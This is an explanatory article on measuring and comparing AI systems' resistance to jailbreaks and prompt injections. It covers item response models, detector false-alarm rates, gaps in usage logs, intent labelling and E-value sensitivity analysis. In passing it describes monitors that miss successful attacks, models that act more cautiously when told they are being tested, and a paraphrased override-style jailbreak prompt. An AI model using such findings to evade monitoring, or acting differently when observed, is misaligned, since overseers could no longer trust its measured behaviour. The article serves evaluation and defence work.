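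Even for attackers, a general examination score is only a rough measure of attacking skill. Success was more closely related to scores on the social science parts of the examination than on the science and engineering parts, and a model trained specially for attacking could do better than its score predicted. The slope also varied with the attack method, and stronger methods produced steeper curves. The recent frontier models in the study all scored higher than every attacker, so there are no results for them against an attacker with an equal or higher score. Panfilov and colleagues also forecast how human attackers will fare by assigning people a score of 89.8%, but they didn't test any human attackers. Human attackers' results on a practice system would measure their skill more directly.

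### How well the models fit real safety results

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted IRT models to real results from 192 language models on eight safety tests. Each test is a fixed list of prompts with one response to each, so the tests resemble a static attack set more than a contest with adaptive attackers.

The simple model without discrimination failed on all eight tests. Discrimination varied about tenfold between prompts within each test. Adding parameters beyond discrimination brought little further improvement.

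One scale for all eight tests didn't work either. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named these refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some of this separation is unsurprising, because one test measures truthfulness and another measures needless refusals, rather than resistance to attack. HarmBench and AdvBench both consist of harmful requests but belong to different factors (correlated at 0.65), which is more worrying. The judges may partly explain this, because AdvBench shares its factor with only one other test, and those two are the only ones whose judges match set phrases.

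The estimates of discrimination were fragile. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves and fitted each half separately, the 25 most discriminating HarmBench prompts in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other, and the figure for AdvBench was 28%. Adding prior distributions raised these figures to 76% and 68%. An evaluator who picks linking attacks by their estimated discrimination should expect some of them to discriminate less well on other models than estimated.

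*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem more generally. Psychologists developed the standard estimation methods for tests with many people and few questions, whereas AI tests have few models and far more questions. The models' abilities may also be skewed or clustered instead of following a bell curve. Takayama and Shimizu cite the paper as simulation evidence that both differences make IRT less reliable for AI. They add that asking the same model again reduces noise but doesn't add a test-taker, and that related models are not independent. Their remedy uses the probabilities that some models assign to their answers, which suits multiple-choice questions but not most attacks.

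If 13 systems each face an attack once, the margin of error for its difficulty is, by a rough calculation, at least 1.1 in log-odds, more than twice B's advantage over A. With 192 systems, it could fall to 0.28. When a system has faced thousands of attacks, the estimate of its robustness can be much more precise than the estimate of any one attack's difficulty, as long as the difficulty estimates aren't all wrong in the same direction.

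Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show how to check whether a single system fits the model. A *person-fit statistic* flags a system that fails easy items while passing hard ones. For attacks, this pattern might mean that a developer had trained the system on part of the list. The researchers used a hidden instruction to tell models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. When the caution applied only to some prompts, the statistic flagged at least 80% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. When it applied to every prompt, the statistic caught far fewer cases, because the estimated safety score simply rose, by a median of 1.69 in log-odds, which is more than three times the gap between A and B.

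### What adaptive attackers do to the assumptions

A one-scale model with positive discriminations always ranks two systems in the same order, whatever the attack. Adaptive attackers look for attacks that reverse that order. In the tests by He and colleagues described earlier, the classifier PIGuard was ahead of Sandwiching by 1.80 in log-odds on static attacks and behind it by 0.96 on adaptive ones. A one-scale model can't produce both results, whatever difficulties and positive discriminations it uses. The evaluator could give each system a separate robustness score for each type of attack, but would then need links within each type.

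The model allows a little more variation in which attacks are hardest. If all discriminations are equal, the same attacks must be hardest for every system. If they differ, the order can change as robustness rises. In Kang's simulation, for example, the attack type with the lowest difficulty gets past the best product 2.9% of the time, while three types with higher difficulties succeed between 1.5% and 2.3% of the time. But exactly the same attacks must still be hard for two systems with equal robustness. An attack tailored to one system's defences will often break this rule, although some attacks in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena transferred widely between models.

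Adaptive attackers also remove the links between systems, because they write new prompts for each one. A record of a million prompts may contain hardly any that were tried on two systems. One solution is to rate the attackers instead of the prompts, replacing $d$ with each person's skill. Anyone who has attacked two systems then links them. In the Arena, the average participant tried about four of the 13 models, which should be enough to connect them all. Rating attackers assumes that a person who is better than another against one system is also better against the rest. This seems more plausible for people than for prompts, although specialists would be an exception.

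The standard way of fitting these models also assumes that attempts are independent once difficulty and robustness are known. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this assumption can be doubtful even for ordinary AI tests. It is false when someone rewrites a prompt after each refusal. Learning from earlier attempts makes the estimates look too precise and can also bias them. If people attack System J first and K second, and their skill grows by one unit in between, K will look one unit less robust than it is.

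A model that fits the results of single tries usually won't fit the best result of many tries. In the running example, with one try per goal, B's advantage is 0.70 against crude attacks and 0.44 against skilled ones. With 25 independent tries per goal, it is 0.83 against crude attacks and 3.85 against skilled ones. An evaluator therefore can't combine the line from Panfilov and colleagues, which describes the best of up to 25 tries, with success rates for single tries.

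Finally, an attack's estimated difficulty is relative to a particular population of systems at a particular time, because attackers share methods that work and developers train against them. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2025) used answers from people and ten language models to track how well adversarial questions still challenged models between 2020 and 2024. People whose abilities change little are a useful fixed reference for questions they can also answer, but attacks have no such natural reference. Suppose that every success rate in a recurring contest falls by 0.5 in log-odds from one year to the next. The attackers may have become weaker by 0.5 or all the systems more robust by 0.5, and the statistical model makes the same predictions in either case. Testing an unchanged system in both years can show which happened, as with a refreshed attack set,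 provided that the attackers have not learned how to break that system in the meantime.

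## What records of real use leave out

Standardisation and the difficulty models both need a table that lists the kind and outcome of each attack. The evaluator fills in this table during a test, but for a deployed system somebody has to assemble it from logs that the operator keeps mainly to stop abuse. Many attacks are missing from those logs or appear in them without a usable label.

### From attack to published figure

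A hypothetical System T faces 1,000 attacks. A filter blocks 500 of them before they reach the model, so nobody learns how the model would have answered. The model refuses another 400, and 100 succeed. A detector that reads the conversations afterwards flags 30 of the 100 successes, along with some of the refusals and many harmless requests. Reviewers have time to check only some of the flagged conversations, and they confirm some of those. The company then publishes a total, a few instructive cases, or nothing.

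The log also omits any preparation done elsewhere, so an attacker who practised for a week on another model and then broke System T on the first try appears as a single request. The number of attacks also depends on what the operator counts. Someone who rewords a blocked request nine times with the same goal appears as ten attacks if the operator counts requests, but as one if it counts accounts.

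Detectors that read one session at a time miss harmful goals that are spread over many sessions. *Magnet* (2026) examines such goals, where each session looks harmless by itself. If one operator scores whole accounts and another scores single sessions, their records will differ even when their systems and attackers are the same.

### Why most alarms can be false

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are real attacks. If attacks make up a share $\rho$ of all requests, and the detector catches a share TPR of the attacks and has a false-alarm rate of FPR, then

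$$\text{precision} = \frac{\rho\,\text{TPR}}{\rho\,\text{TPR} + (1-\rho)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests would produce these alarms from 100,000 requests:

| Share of attacks | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 50 | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |
| 1 in 20 | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |

The traffic mix can distort an attack success rate in the same way. Suppose that one attack in five succeeds, whether or not the detector flags it, and that an operator treats every alarm as an attack. In the first row, 18 of the 1,089 alarms are successful attacks, a rate of 1.7%. In the last row, 900 of 5,450 are, a rate of 16.5%. Two identical systems then seem to differ tenfold because attacks make up a smaller share of one system's traffic. If reviewers remove the false alarms first, both rates are 20%.

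Reviewers probably won't do so when nearly all the alarms are false. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a site that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of them at that rate, 58% of its alarms are real. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care when the alarm went off. He had no experiments on security staff, but studies of people who monitor industrial plants suggested that most would stop trusting a device long before false alarms became that common.

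In principle, an operator could skip the review and estimate the number of attacks from the alarms, using the correction for a judge's errors given earlier. For the first row, the correction gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true attack rate. But an operator who believed the false-alarm rate was 1.05% instead of 1% would estimate 44 attacks instead of 100. When attacks are rare, the estimate depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, which hardly anyone knows precisely enough.

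Published tests of detectors give little help with this because they usually contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of attack in an agent's actions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One detector they built had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. By the formula above, the same detector would have a precision of about 80% in a test where half the sessions were attacks.

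Precision also depends on the harmless traffic. When Abbasi and colleagues kept the share of attacks at 2% and changed only the share of harmless sessions that resemble attacks, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. An assistant for security professionals would have many such sessions, while a recipe assistant would have hardly any.

### Detectors in front of real users

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how much a false-alarm rate set in the laboratory changes on real requests. They tested four detectors that read signals inside a model as it processes a prompt, plus a simpler one that reads only the text, on four small open models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. On a second collection of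 real conversations, WildChat, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Because they used only 200 prompts to set each threshold, chance could raise a rate to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that too.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) contains a more extreme case. In one setting, a threshold chosen partly using 183 harmless conversations written by a language model flagged about 91% of WildChat conversations.

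Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brings false alarms back down, but the detectors then miss more attacks. On Llama 2, MTK's average detection rate over twelve families of published attacks fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. With false alarms limited to 1%, no detector that reads a model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. At those rates, if one request in 1,000 were an attack, about 4% of alarms would be real.

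When comparing two systems, the variation between models is a bigger problem than the low average. With the 5% budget, MTK caught all the attacks of one family on Mistral but only 0.2% of them on Llama 3. Two operators who ran the same detector on those two models would conclude that the family was common on one and absent from the other. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that changing only the detector's reference examples could move the Mistral figure anywhere between 0% and 100%. On Llama 2, detection of the same family rose from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

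These are small, fairly old models facing published attacks, and the attackers did not adapt to the detectors, so the figures don't measure how well the large developers' own monitors work. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) notes that there were no public evaluations of those monitors, so outsiders have no detection rate they can use to correct a developer's count of detected attacks.

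### Blocked attempts and unnoticed successes

System T's filter blocked 500 of the 1,000 attacks on it, and 100 of the rest succeeded. The filter is part of the target system, so the blocked attacks count as failures, and T's attack success rate is 100 / 1,000 = 10%. If the filter's supplier keeps the log of blocked requests and the operator has only the rest, the operator will calculate 100 / 500 = 20%. Anyone comparing two operators' rates first has to find out whether each rate includes blocked attacks.

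An operator who plans to remove the filter can't tell from the record how the model would have responded to the blocked requests. If it would have refused them all, the success rate without the filter would be 10%, and if it would have complied with them all, 60%. (The next section covers such bounds.) Sending the stored requests to the model offline narrows the range, but it shows only the model's first reply, not what the attacker would have tried next.

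Successes that nobody notices are missing from the count altogether. Let System U also receive 1,000 attacks.

| | System T | System U |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 100 | 60 |
| Successes detected | 30 | 54 |
| Share of successes detected | 30% | 90% |
| Success rate in the record | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| True success rate | 10% | 6% |

U is safer than T, but its operator reports nearly twice as many successful attacks because its detector catches three times as large a share of them. If T's operator installed an equally good detector, T's recorded successful attacks would triple, and a regulator who ranked companies by reported incidents would penalize the operator for improving its detection.

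Dividing by detected attacks instead of all attacks helps only if the detector finds failures and successes equally well. If T's detector caught 30% of both, the record would hold 30 successes and 270 failures, and the rate would be the true 10%. But a detector probably catches a request more easily when the model also recognises it as harmful. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports this pattern in its title. If the detector caught 90% of T's failures and 30% of its successes, the recorded rate would be 30 / 840 = 3.6%.

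The missed successes are too rare to find reliably by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations. If T's 70 missed successes lie among a million requests, a sample of 10,000 will contain fewer than one on average. Finding none in that sample would still be compatible with up to about 300 in the million. An operator can learn more by planting test attacks with known outcomes and counting how many the detector catches. The resulting catch rate applies to attacks like the planted ones, but real attackers may have found others.

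A company can also estimate how many attacks it has missed by comparing two separate ways of finding them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses both proactive detection and reports from users, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Suppose that a company's detectors find 40 successful attacks, its users report 20, and 10 are on both lists. The detectors found half of the attacks that users reported. If the two lists are independent, the detectors also found about half of all successful attacks, so there were about 80. This method might work for prompt injections, because their victims have a reason to report them, but it won't work for jailbreaks, because users are unlikely to report their own.

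### The missing label for intent

A poisoner, a toxicologist and a novelist may all ask how a poison acts, and the log would contain the same words each time. Whether a full answer counts as a successful attack may depend on which of them asked. Intent is also a covariate, because people with a strong reason to get something try harder to get it.

Researchers who label intent set different boundaries between categories. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on safety training, uses three levels: definitely benign, unclear, and definitely malicious. The middle level covers requests that look benign but have harmful uses. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) lets annotators label an innocent-looking query malicious if its likely intent and consequences suggest that it is. The question about poison could therefore be labeled unclear in the first study and malicious in the second.

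People given the same instructions still disagree about which prompts are harmful. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to infer the user's purpose from the prompt alone, describe it in a sentence, and judge whether the prompt was safe or harmful. Agreement on that judgment was 0.55 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' labels matched the original ones in the source dataset for only 72% of prompts, and most of the disagreements were on adversarial prompts. People would probably agree more often on ordinary traffic, since Ferrao and colleagues deliberately picked prompts that had confused a classifier, but a comparison of attacks depends on the prompts that people find hard.

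Labelling what someone asks for seems easier than labelling why they ask for it. In *WildSEEK* (2026), two people who sorted user queries by type of request agreed with an average kappa of 0.80. The contrast with 0.55 is only suggestive because the tasks and data differ. Still, it favours adjusting for the kind of attack before adjusting for motive.

A stated purpose is poor evidence of a user's intent. *JavelinGuard* (2025) criticizes a public test set for labeling one prompt a jailbreak, arguing that the prompt's purpose is purely academic. In it, the user asks for help translating a historical novel, says the work is for a class, and tells the model to override all previous requests. *JavelinGuard* may well be right about the purpose, but an attacker could make the same claim about coursework.

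People sometimes disclose their purpose outside the log. In *RICoTA*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) collected 609 prompts from conversations that users of a Korean social chatbot had posted on a forum, and used them to test whether language models can recognise what a user was trying out. These posts are better evidence of intent than the log, but they come from people happy to show their attempts to strangers, which excludes most criminals.

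### Account history, persistence and later use

An operator who lacks a statement of the user's intent can use indirect signs, such as whether a strange request is out of character given the account's history. But a new account has no history, and a professional tester's history looks more suspicious than a careful criminal's.

Repeated alarms are better evidence of an attacker than a single alarm, but much less so if harmless users also tend to trigger the detector repeatedly. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers a site with so few hackers that a user flagged by even a good detector may still be more likely to be harmless, and proposes waiting before responding. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is an attacker and that the detector flags 90% of attackers' sessions and 1% of other users' sessions. After one alarm, the chance that the user is an attacker is 8%. If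 the user's next session also triggers an alarm, the chance rises to 89%, provided that a harmless user's alarms are independent of each other. They rarely are, because someone like a crime writer who triggers the detector once is likely to do so again. If a harmless user who has triggered one alarm has a 50% chance of triggering another, the chance that the user is an attacker after two alarms is only 14%.

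What a user does with the answer is the best evidence of their intent, but it usually happens outside the system, and it exists only when the attack succeeded. An operator who relies on this evidence will know far more about the intent behind successful attacks than behind failed ones.

### When the outcome decides the label

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, define a jailbreak as any conversation that produces harmful content, "regardless of user intent", because intent is difficult to measure reliably in real data. Taken literally, this definition would leave no failed jailbreaks to count. In practice, they score both sides of 2.2 million conversations for toxic language. They count a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the assistant are toxic (36,288 cases),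 and as an unsuccessful one if only the user is (73,941).

By that count, about 33% of attempts succeeded. But a politely worded request for something dangerous counts as a normal conversation, and so does the answer to it. This misclassification also weakens the paper's main finding, that real jailbreaks are hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, because attacks skillful enough to avoid toxic language are counted as ordinary conversations.

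In a comparison between systems, a label that depends on the outcome is more harmful because it can hide a real difference. Suppose Systems L and M each receive 1,000 requests from the same mixture of people, and 100 succeed on L and 400 on M. If an analyst labels successful requests malicious and failed ones curious, L seems to have faced 100 malicious requests and M 400. Both systems then have the same success rate within each label (100% for malicious requests and 0% for curious ones), so standardising to the pooled mix gives both a rate of 25%. The adjustment removes L's entire 30-point advantage and makes it look like a difference in users.

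Reviewers who read whole conversations may unintentionally do a milder version of this. If they label every success as malicious but only half of the failures, the standardised rates are 11.4% for L and 35.7% for M, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to about 24. Hiding the response from whoever assigns the label, as Ferrao and colleagues did, and showing them only the first message prevents this.

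### Attackers choose their targets

In an April 2026 post on prompt injections found on the public web, Google notes that attackers tend to weigh costs against benefits. It expects more attacks because AI systems have become more valuable targets and automation has made attacking them cheaper. The same reasoning applies when attackers choose between two systems. An assistant with access to bank accounts attracts people who would ignore a recipe assistant. Reputation also affects who attacks a system, since casual attackers are drawn to one known to be easy to break, and those who want to prove their skill may prefer one thought to be unbreakable.

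A system's robustness therefore helps determine its mix of attacks, as suggested earlier for System B. Suppose the operator of System V installs a better filter and most casual attackers leave.

| System V | Crude attacks | Skilled attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 450 of 9,000 succeed (5%) | 400 of 1,000 succeed (40%) | 850 of 10,000 (8.5%) |
| After | 10 of 1,000 succeed (1%) | 350 of 1,000 succeed (35%) | 360 of 2,000 (18%) |

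The attack success rate has more than doubled, although the filter works better against both kinds of attack and the number of successes has fallen by 490. Standardising to the old mix of attacks gives an after-rate of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 4.4%, which correctly shows an improvement. On 10,000 attacks, that is 440 successes, or 410 fewer than before. The adjustment leaves out the other 80 of the 490, which disappeared because attackers went away.

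Whether to adjust for deterred attacks depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how well V resists the attacks it actually faces should adjust for them. V's operator is affected by every incident and so also benefits from deterrence, and should look at successful attacks per month or per million requests of all kinds.

The deterred attackers may move to another system. Suppose that System W has the same record that V had before the change, and that V's 8,000 departing crude attacks go to W. W now lets through 850 of 17,000 crude attacks and 400 of 1,000 skilled ones. That is 400 more successful attacks than before, but W looks safer because the success rate falls from 8.5% to 6.9%. V looks worse despite having 490 fewer successful attacks. Across both systems, successful attacks fall by only 90, so V's operator would be wrong to claim that the filter prevented 490.

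The adjustment also assumes that the crude attackers who stayed are like those who left. If those who stayed are more skilled, V's 1% rate after the filter was added understates the filter's effect.

### What developers and platforms have published

Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts. The figures below come from the February 2025, August 2025 and July 2026 editions of its Transparency Hub.

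| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Bans rose more than sixteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The hub gives no total number of accounts, so readers can't calculate ban rates. The counts also measure removed people or programs rather than attacks. The February 2025 edition mentions violations of the Usage Policy as the reason for enforcement, while the July 2026 edition adds the terms of service and the policy on supported regions, so the later count may include people who attacked nothing and only signed up from an unsupported country. The rise could come from more abuse, better detection, more automated sign-ups or broader enforcement.

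Appeals are only a weak check on mistaken bans. The number of bans Anthropic overturned equaled about 4% of the number of appeals in the earliest period and 11% in the latest, but the number of people who appealed was only 3% to 5% of the number banned. Those who didn't appeal may have broken the rules, or may have switched to another service.

Developers also publish accounts of individual campaigns. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 presents selected cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on incident investigations by the security firm Mandiant, on Google's Gemini models and on the group's own research. These cases prove that a kind of misuse occurs and can show how it unfolded. The number of cases depends on what investigators looked for and chose to describe, so a company that reports more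 of them may just have more investigators.

Prompt injections on web pages are easier to count, because anyone can search the pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive, for phrases typical of such attacks. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them, on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. The confirmed injections were on only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts, and the sites' own operators had placed four-fifths of them. Many of those operators wanted to protect their content or identify bots, so the intent behind an injection is no clearer than that behind a chat message.

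This figure is a rate per page, but comparing AI systems requires knowing how often each system reads a page with an injection and what it does then. An injection could reach an agent thousands of times if the page is popular, or never if it is abandoned. Khodayari and colleagues separately measured how often models followed injections, in 5,200 controlled trials on 13 models. The rate reached 8% for smaller models given plain text and was 0.2% to 1.1% when the input kept the structure of the page.

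Google searched the same archive and reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but didn't give the number for either month. Like Khodayari and colleagues, who rejected 57% of their matches, Google found that most matches from a naive search were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. But the two surveys used different search phrases and categories, and neither distinguishes between the AI systems that might read the pages.

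None of these published figures can be used to compare two developers' systems. The closest usable comparison from real use is between versions of one service over time. In the WildChat data, Creo and colleagues found that users' toxicity stayed about level while the assistant's dropped in June 2023, which they attribute to updates of OpenAI's models. The change was modest, at −0.217 on a scale from −1 to 1 where they treat magnitudes below 0.15 as negligible. A change in detection is unlikely to explain the drop, because the same program scored users and assistant throughout. A change in the users' skill or aims could still explain it, since a toxicity score measures neither.

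## How much a hidden difference between attackers could change the result

Standardisation removes the effect of recorded attack features, but records of real use usually don't include the attackers' intent or skill. An evaluator can't rule out that an unrecorded feature distorts the comparison, but can use a *sensitivity analysis* to work out how strong its influence would have to be to overturn the result, and then judge whether an influence that strong is likely.

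Most of the methods below come from medical statistics and economics. No well-known work uses them to compare the robustness of AI systems, so the applications to attacks are illustrations.

### Cornfield's argument about smoking

By the late 1950s, it was clear that cigarette smokers developed lung cancer far more often than non-smokers. But nobody had randomly assigned people to smoke, and critics suggested that some bodily trait made people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959) that the excess risk was too large for such a trait to explain.

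Suppose that smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, that smoking is harmless, and that a hormone causes the difference. Let $p_1$ be the share of smokers who produce the hormone, $p_0$ the share of non-smokers who do, and $r$ the factor by which it multiplies the risk of cancer. Smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is then

$$\frac{1+(r-1)\,p_1}{1+(r-1)\,p_0}.$$

If the hormone is more common among smokers, this ratio can't exceed $r$ or $p_1/p_0$. To explain the smokers' higher risk, the hormone or any other hidden trait would therefore have to multiply the risk by at least nine and be at least nine times as common among smokers.

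In the running example, 40% of skilled attacks succeed on System A and 30% on System B, a *risk ratio* of 1.33. By the same argument, a hidden trait could explain the gap only if it were at least 1.33 times as common among the skilled attacks on A and made success at least 1.33 times as likely. Many traits could meet those conditions, so a hidden trait is much harder to rule out here than it is for the link between smoking and cancer.

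### Rosenbaum's bounds

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum measures hidden differences with a single number, Γ (gamma). *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) describes Γ as the largest possible ratio between the odds of exposure for two units with the same recorded features. Here, the units are attacks, and exposure means reaching A instead of B. Random assignment would make Γ equal to 1. The evaluator raises Γ until the result is no longer statistically significant.

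Suppose an evaluator pairs each of the 1,000 skilled attacks on A with a similar-looking one on B. Only the attack on A succeeds in 280 pairs, and only the attack on B succeeds in 180. If the systems were equally robust and Γ were 1, these 460 pairs should split about evenly, and 280 to 180 would be very unlikely. If the systems were equally robust but Γ were 1.3, the attack on A could be the one that succeeds in up to 1.3/2.3 = 57% of these pairs, or about 260, and 280 would be within the normal range of chance. A hidden trait that raised the odds of choosing A by 30% could therefore undermine the result if it also predicted success almost perfectly.

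Γ is easy to misread because it compares odds. Suppose half of attackers are professionals, who choose A 70% of the time, and the rest choose it 30% of the time. Professionals are 2.33 times as likely to choose A, but their odds of choosing it are 5.4 times as high. VanderWeele and colleagues use these figures to warn that anyone who reads odds ratios as risk ratios will overestimate a result's robustness to confounding.

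### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced a measure that treats the trait's link to exposure and its link to the outcome separately. Let $g$ be how many times as common the trait is among the attacks on A as among those on B, and $h$ how many times as likely an attack with the trait is to succeed as one without it, on the same system. (For a trait with many levels, each is the largest such ratio between levels or groups.) The trait can then multiply the observed risk ratio by at most

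$$\frac{g\,h}{g+h-1}.$$

The *E-value* is the smallest value that $g$ and $h$ could both have if the trait explained the whole gap. Setting $g = h = x$ and the formula equal to the observed risk ratio RR gives $x^2 - 2\,\text{RR}\,x + \text{RR} = 0$, so

$$\text{E-value} = \text{RR} + \sqrt{\text{RR}\,(\text{RR}-1)}.$$

When the risk ratio is below 1, the formula uses its inverse. The E-value for skilled attacks on A and B is 1.33 + √(1.33 × 0.33) = 2.0.

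Suppose the hidden trait is being a paid professional. To explain the whole gap with $g$ and $h$ equal, professionals would have to make up twice as large a share of the skilled attacks on A as on B, and succeed twice as often as other skilled attackers. These ratios would be just enough if professionals made every skilled attack on A and half of those on B. If professionals succeed 40% of the time against either system and others 20%, the success rates are 40% on A and 30% on B, as observed.

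If 60% of A's attackers and 30% of B's were professionals, the same twofold advantage would produce a risk ratio of only 1.6/1.3 = 1.23. After adjusting for this, A's rate would still be about 1.08 times B's, so B would keep a small real lead. The E-value assumes the trait is distributed in the way that distorts the comparison most, so a trait as strong as the E-value could explain the gap but often won't.

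The smaller the difference in how common professionals are on the two systems, the larger their advantage in success rate must be. If professionals were only 1.5 times as common on A, they would have to succeed at least four times as often as other skilled attackers. If they were only 1.33 times as common, which is Cornfield's minimum, no finite advantage would be enough. This is why *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015), which derives the formula, describes its conclusions as much stronger than Cornfield's original conditions.

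Chance matters as well, so VanderWeele and Ding recommend a second E-value for the confidence limit nearest to 1. For skilled attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio is 1.23 to 1.45, and the lower limit gives an E-value of about 1.76. If the risk ratio stayed at 1.33, ten times as many attacks would raise this E-value to about 1.92, and more data could never raise it above 2.0.

An evaluator who has only an odds ratio, for example from a difficulty model, needs to convert it to an approximate risk ratio before calculating the E-value. When at least 15% of attacks succeed, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio. For skilled attacks, the odds ratio of 1.56 gives an E-value of 1.80 with this conversion and a misleading 2.49 without it.

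### Whether 2.0 is a large E-value

VanderWeele and Ding set no cut-off, but they note that traits with twofold or threefold links to both exposure and outcome are uncommon in medicine and social science. For attacks, a reassuring E-value should be higher. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, suggest comparing the E-value with the effects of covariates the study measured. In the running example, skilled attacks are 20 to 30 times as likely to succeed as crude ones, and their share is eight times as large on B as on A, so another trait with a twofold effect would be unsurprising. The earlier split of "skilled" into experts and amateurs was one such trait, since experts sent twice as large a share of the attacks on A and succeeded three times as often.

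A hidden difference undermines B's lead only if the skilled attackers on A are better than those on B. If whatever drew so many skilled attackers to B also drew the best ones, B's real lead is larger than it looks. An evaluator who knows why people attack each system can sometimes rule out one of these possibilities.

Published contest results allow the same calculation. The last two rows use rates per attempt from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

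| Comparison | Success rates | Risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, skilled attacks | 40% and 30% | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| A and B, crude attacks | 2% and 1% | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.3% and 1.0% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5% and 0.5% | 17 | 33.5 |

The E-value of 1.9 supports the earlier caution about the gap between Haiku and Sonnet. To explain the gap between Gemini and Opus, a hidden trait of the attackers would need risk ratios of about 33 with both the model they attacked and their success, or an even higher ratio with one if the other were lower, which is hard to believe.

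The E-value of 3.4 for crude attacks offers limited reassurance because only 20 crude attacks succeeded on B. The E-value for the confidence limit is 1.84, close to the 1.76 for skilled attacks.

### The dispute over E-values

Critics object that an E-value is just the risk ratio in another form and adds no information about the hidden trait. VanderWeele and colleagues accept that it is a transformation but argue that few people can do it in their heads. They compare two imaginary studies that both find a risk ratio of 1.18, with confidence intervals of 1.04 to 1.33 and 1.12 to 1.24. Readers would probably treat the two studies alike, but the E-values for the lower limits are 1.24 and 1.49.

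Critics disagree more seriously about which way the E-value misleads. *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, by Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), warns that automatic calculation gives researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding, and points out that dozens of modest traits could have a combined effect stronger than a high E-value. Others think a low E-value causes needless alarm, because adjusting for recorded features may already remove most of a hidden trait's effect.

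Sjölander and Greenland (2022) show in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* that E-values can be either. They used Swedish records of 288,253 cancer patients to study whether certain painkillers were linked to later psychiatric diagnoses. They treated the risk ratio after adjustment for 14 covariates as the truth, then left covariates out to see what happened.

Leaving out all 14 covariates changed the risk ratio from 1.15 to 1.24, a bias of only 7%. The E-value for 1.24 was 1.79. Together, the covariates had a link of at least 9.93 to painkiller use and 261 to diagnosis, far above the E-value. With those values, the formula gave a lower limit of 0.13 for the true ratio, which is useless. Including the five most influential covariates reduced the bias to below 1%, but the lower limit was still only 0.70.

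The ratios were huge because they compare the most extreme combinations of traits, however rare. VanderWeele and colleagues reply that researchers can group a trait into a few broad levels and accept a nearly unbiased result. In one of their examples, a trait has an unlimited link to exposure and a 55.6-fold link to the outcome. Grouping the trait into five levels reduces these links to 2.17-fold and 1.55-fold and leaves a bias below 1%. Sjölander and Greenland agree that this can work in theory, but doubt that researchers could guess sensible values for hypothetical groups of an unmeasured trait.

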